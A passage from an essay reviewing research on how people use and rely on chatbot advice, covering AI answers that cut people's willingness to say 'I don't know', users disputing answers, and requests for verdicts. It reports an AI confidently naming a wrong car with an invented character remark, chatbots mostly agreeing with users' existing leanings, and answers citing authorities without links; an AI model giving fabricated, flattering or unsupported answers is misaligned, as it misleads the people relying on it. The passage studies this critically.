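People did not clearly prefer the retrained models either. The researchers showed 198 participants original answers alongside answers from the retrained models. Participants asked which they preferred chose the retrained model's answer 46% of the time. Those asked to suppose they wanted to reason the situation out for themselves chose it 53% of the time. The instruction made a significant difference, but 53% was not clearly different from an even split. The paper's first version had reported that this second group preferred the retrained models.

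Both methods clearly changed the models' answers, at least as judged by another language model. Cheng and colleagues haven't tested whether users who receive such answers ask different questions or make their own decisions more often.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People can reasonably stay undecided about a personal decision for a while. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit uncertainty when an AI offers an answer, though it used questions of fact rather than personal decisions.

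In five experiments with 3,132 people in total, participants answered six questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. One question was what vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. She drives a Toyota Aygo, but in one reply the AI named a 2007 Fiat 500 and added that the car reflected her practical and resourceful nature.

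The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
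| 4 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people chose whether to see the AI's answer. In the last it appeared automatically, with much the same result.

Without money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly, while people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. In Experiment 2, the only one to measure confidence, confidence rose with AI from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents this increase alongside the fall in declined questions from 44% to 3%, but the fall comes from a different experiment. In Experiment 2, declined questions fell from 17% to 1%.

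Financial incentives led people to consult the AI somewhat less and answer more accurately, but using the AI still lost them money. In experiment 4, people who saw its answers got 14% of questions right, declined to answer 7% and got 79% wrong. They lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than a cent for people without the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, so following it could still have been sensible. Someone used to a chatbot being right three times out of four could reasonably give its answer and report about 75% confidence, which is close to what people reported. More advanced chatbots were often right on five of the six questions. Nobody has tested whether people decline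 as rarely when the advice is usually correct, though declining less would often be the better choice then.

The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse. Many people must have remembered enough of the film to answer correctly on their own, but they went with the AI's answer instead. The experiments didn't vary whether the AI gave supporting detail, so they can't show whether remarks like the one about Monica's character made its answer more persuasive.

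### Asking without obeying

People who consult a chatbot as an oracle can ignore its verdict and still use it to discover what they want. Cheng and colleagues cite research on coin flips in which people's feelings about the outcome reflected the preferences they had stated beforehand. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a new job and feels disappointed when it says yes has learned that she would rather stay in her current one.

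A chatbot is less suited to this than a coin because it can adapt to the person asking. In the donation experiment, the AI mostly went along with what people were already inclined to do, and an agreeable verdict gives them little to react against. A chatbot also gives reasons, unlike a coin, and four sensible reasons for taking the job might persuade someone to dismiss her disappointment, though no one seems to have tested this.

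Many users do push back. In records of real conversations, Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of replies to a checkable claim or recommendation. The rate was 25.2% in WildChat, the collection that Cheng and colleagues also used, and 30.3% in conversations that people had shared publicly. The second rate may be higher partly because people like to share a chatbot's mistakes.

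This scrutiny varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers. Conversations about technical help were nearly three times as likely to be in that group as conversations about writing (14.0% against 5.2%). Wrong technical answers can be easier to notice because the code still crashes, whereas someone who asks whether a friend is angry may never find out that the answer was wrong.

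Chatbots' answers also gave users little to check. Nearly a third appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. After allowing for false positives from the program that detected these appeals, the researchers estimate that they were about 16 times as common as web addresses, though the saved records may be missing some links.

Users did not consistently scrutinize answers more or less when the chatbot displayed its reasoning. In the publicly shared conversations, they were more likely to dispute answers that came with a reasoning trace, and in WildChat they were less likely to do so. Both results are correlations, and the two collections differ in their models and users.

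The 28.7% is an imperfect measure of how independent people are. Someone who asks "Should I text him?", reads "yes" and sends the text may never reply to the chatbot, and so would not appear in the data. Biswas and Lin also don't report how often people dispute the personal verdicts they asked for.

The 520-person experiment comes closest to measuring the effect of these requests, because participants stated which way they were leaning before and after the conversation. Those who made at least one oracle request shifted by 1.16 points on average, compared with 0.89 for those who made none. The chatbot's verdict may have caused the larger shift, or people who were less settled to begin with may have been more likely to ask for one.

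People who knew they were talking to an AI were more likely to ask it to judge or decide for them, but they did not shift more overall. This is only weak evidence that the requests were harmless, because the share of people who made one was just 14 percentage points higher in the AI condition. Even if asking caused the whole 0.27-point difference in shift between people who asked and people who didn't, the two conditions would differ by only about 0.04 points, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect. A better test would randomly assign people to ask for either a verdict or a list of considerations, then track what they decided.
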